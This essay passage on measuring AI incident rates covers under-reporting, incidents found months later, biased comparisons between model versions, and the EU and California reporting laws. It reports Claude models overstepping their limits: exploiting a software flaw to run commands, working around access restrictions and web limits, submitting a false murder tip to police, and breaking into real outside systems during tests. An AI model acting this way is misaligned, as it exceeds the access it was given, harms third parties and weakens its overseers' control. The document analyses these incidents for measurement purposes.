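If people report one incident in ten, it takes 100,000 uses without a report to establish what 10,000 would establish with full reporting. If they report one in 100, a system that fails 300 times in 10,000 uses could still have no reported incidents.

Under-reporting can also reverse a comparison. Suppose two assistants are each used 10,000 times, and the log contains ten incidents for the first and five for the second. If the first assistant's users report 20% of incidents and the second's report 5%, the true numbers are about 50 and 100, so the assistant with fewer entries is twice as likely to fail. This can easily happen if one company has a prominent button for reporting problems and the other hides its complaint form.

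Road safety researchers have estimated $r$ for human drivers, who fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Few AI products have a comparable estimate. The calculation also assumes that uses are independent, so 10,000 requests from one law firm may provide no evidence about a fault that appears only in medical questions.

### Incidents discovered months later

Some incidents are missing from a log only because nobody has found them yet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude. In different cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considered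 the real-world impact minimal.

On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a site about unsolved murders and used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip suggesting that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

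The police therefore had a record of the incident all along, but no reason to connect it with an AI model. They criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). For most of the summer, any count of AI incidents that relied on the police would have missed this one.

A company can also miss incidents when it searches its own records. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident dating from January. It involved an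 early version of Claude Opus 4.6, whose finished version had long been in public use by August.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A useful incident rate would divide by the number of tests in which the model could have reached a real system. The full 481 million is a poor denominator because the search deliberately included many other transcripts, and most of the total came from work in which a break-in may have been impossible.

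Delay is a particular problem for anyone comparing a new version with an old one. Imagine a system that causes 20 incidents every month. Its developer finds a quarter of them by the end of the same month, half by the end of the next, three-quarters a month after that and the rest in the fourth month. At the end of June, the log would look like this:

| Month of incident | True number | Found by the end of June |
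|---|---|---|
| March | 20 | 20 |
| April | 20 | 15 |
| May | 20 | 10 |
| June | 20 | 5 |

If the developer released a new version on May 1, its first two months would appear to have less than half as many incidents as the previous two months, even though nothing had changed. A fairer comparison would count only incidents found within the same length of time after they happened. The June figure of 5 would then be compared with the 5 that the developer had found by the end of March.

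### Reporting duties

New laws require some AI developers to report serious incidents themselves instead of leaving the reporting to journalists. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice, which several leading developers have signed, sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

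The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents. They must normally do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 if someone has died. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the reports could cover the kind of unfair loan decision that newspapers miss. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028.

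California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape oversight. A false tip that ends up in a spam folder would almost certainly not qualify.

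These duties should reduce the influence of press attention, but they would not have made Anthropic find the January break-in any sooner, because the deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident. Developers who look harder for incidents will also have more to report, so careful developers may look worst in the first official counts. Outsiders will see little of the detail, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests and instead requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

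Neither law requires developers to publish the amount of use alongside the incidents. California's plan for driverless cars does, since it requires miles as well as crashes. The equivalent for a chat assistant would be the number of conversations, and for an agent the number of tasks in which it could have affected a real system. Developers already hold much of this information. OpenAI, for example, needed it to calculate misbehaviour rates per 100,000 replies for its GPT-5 models.
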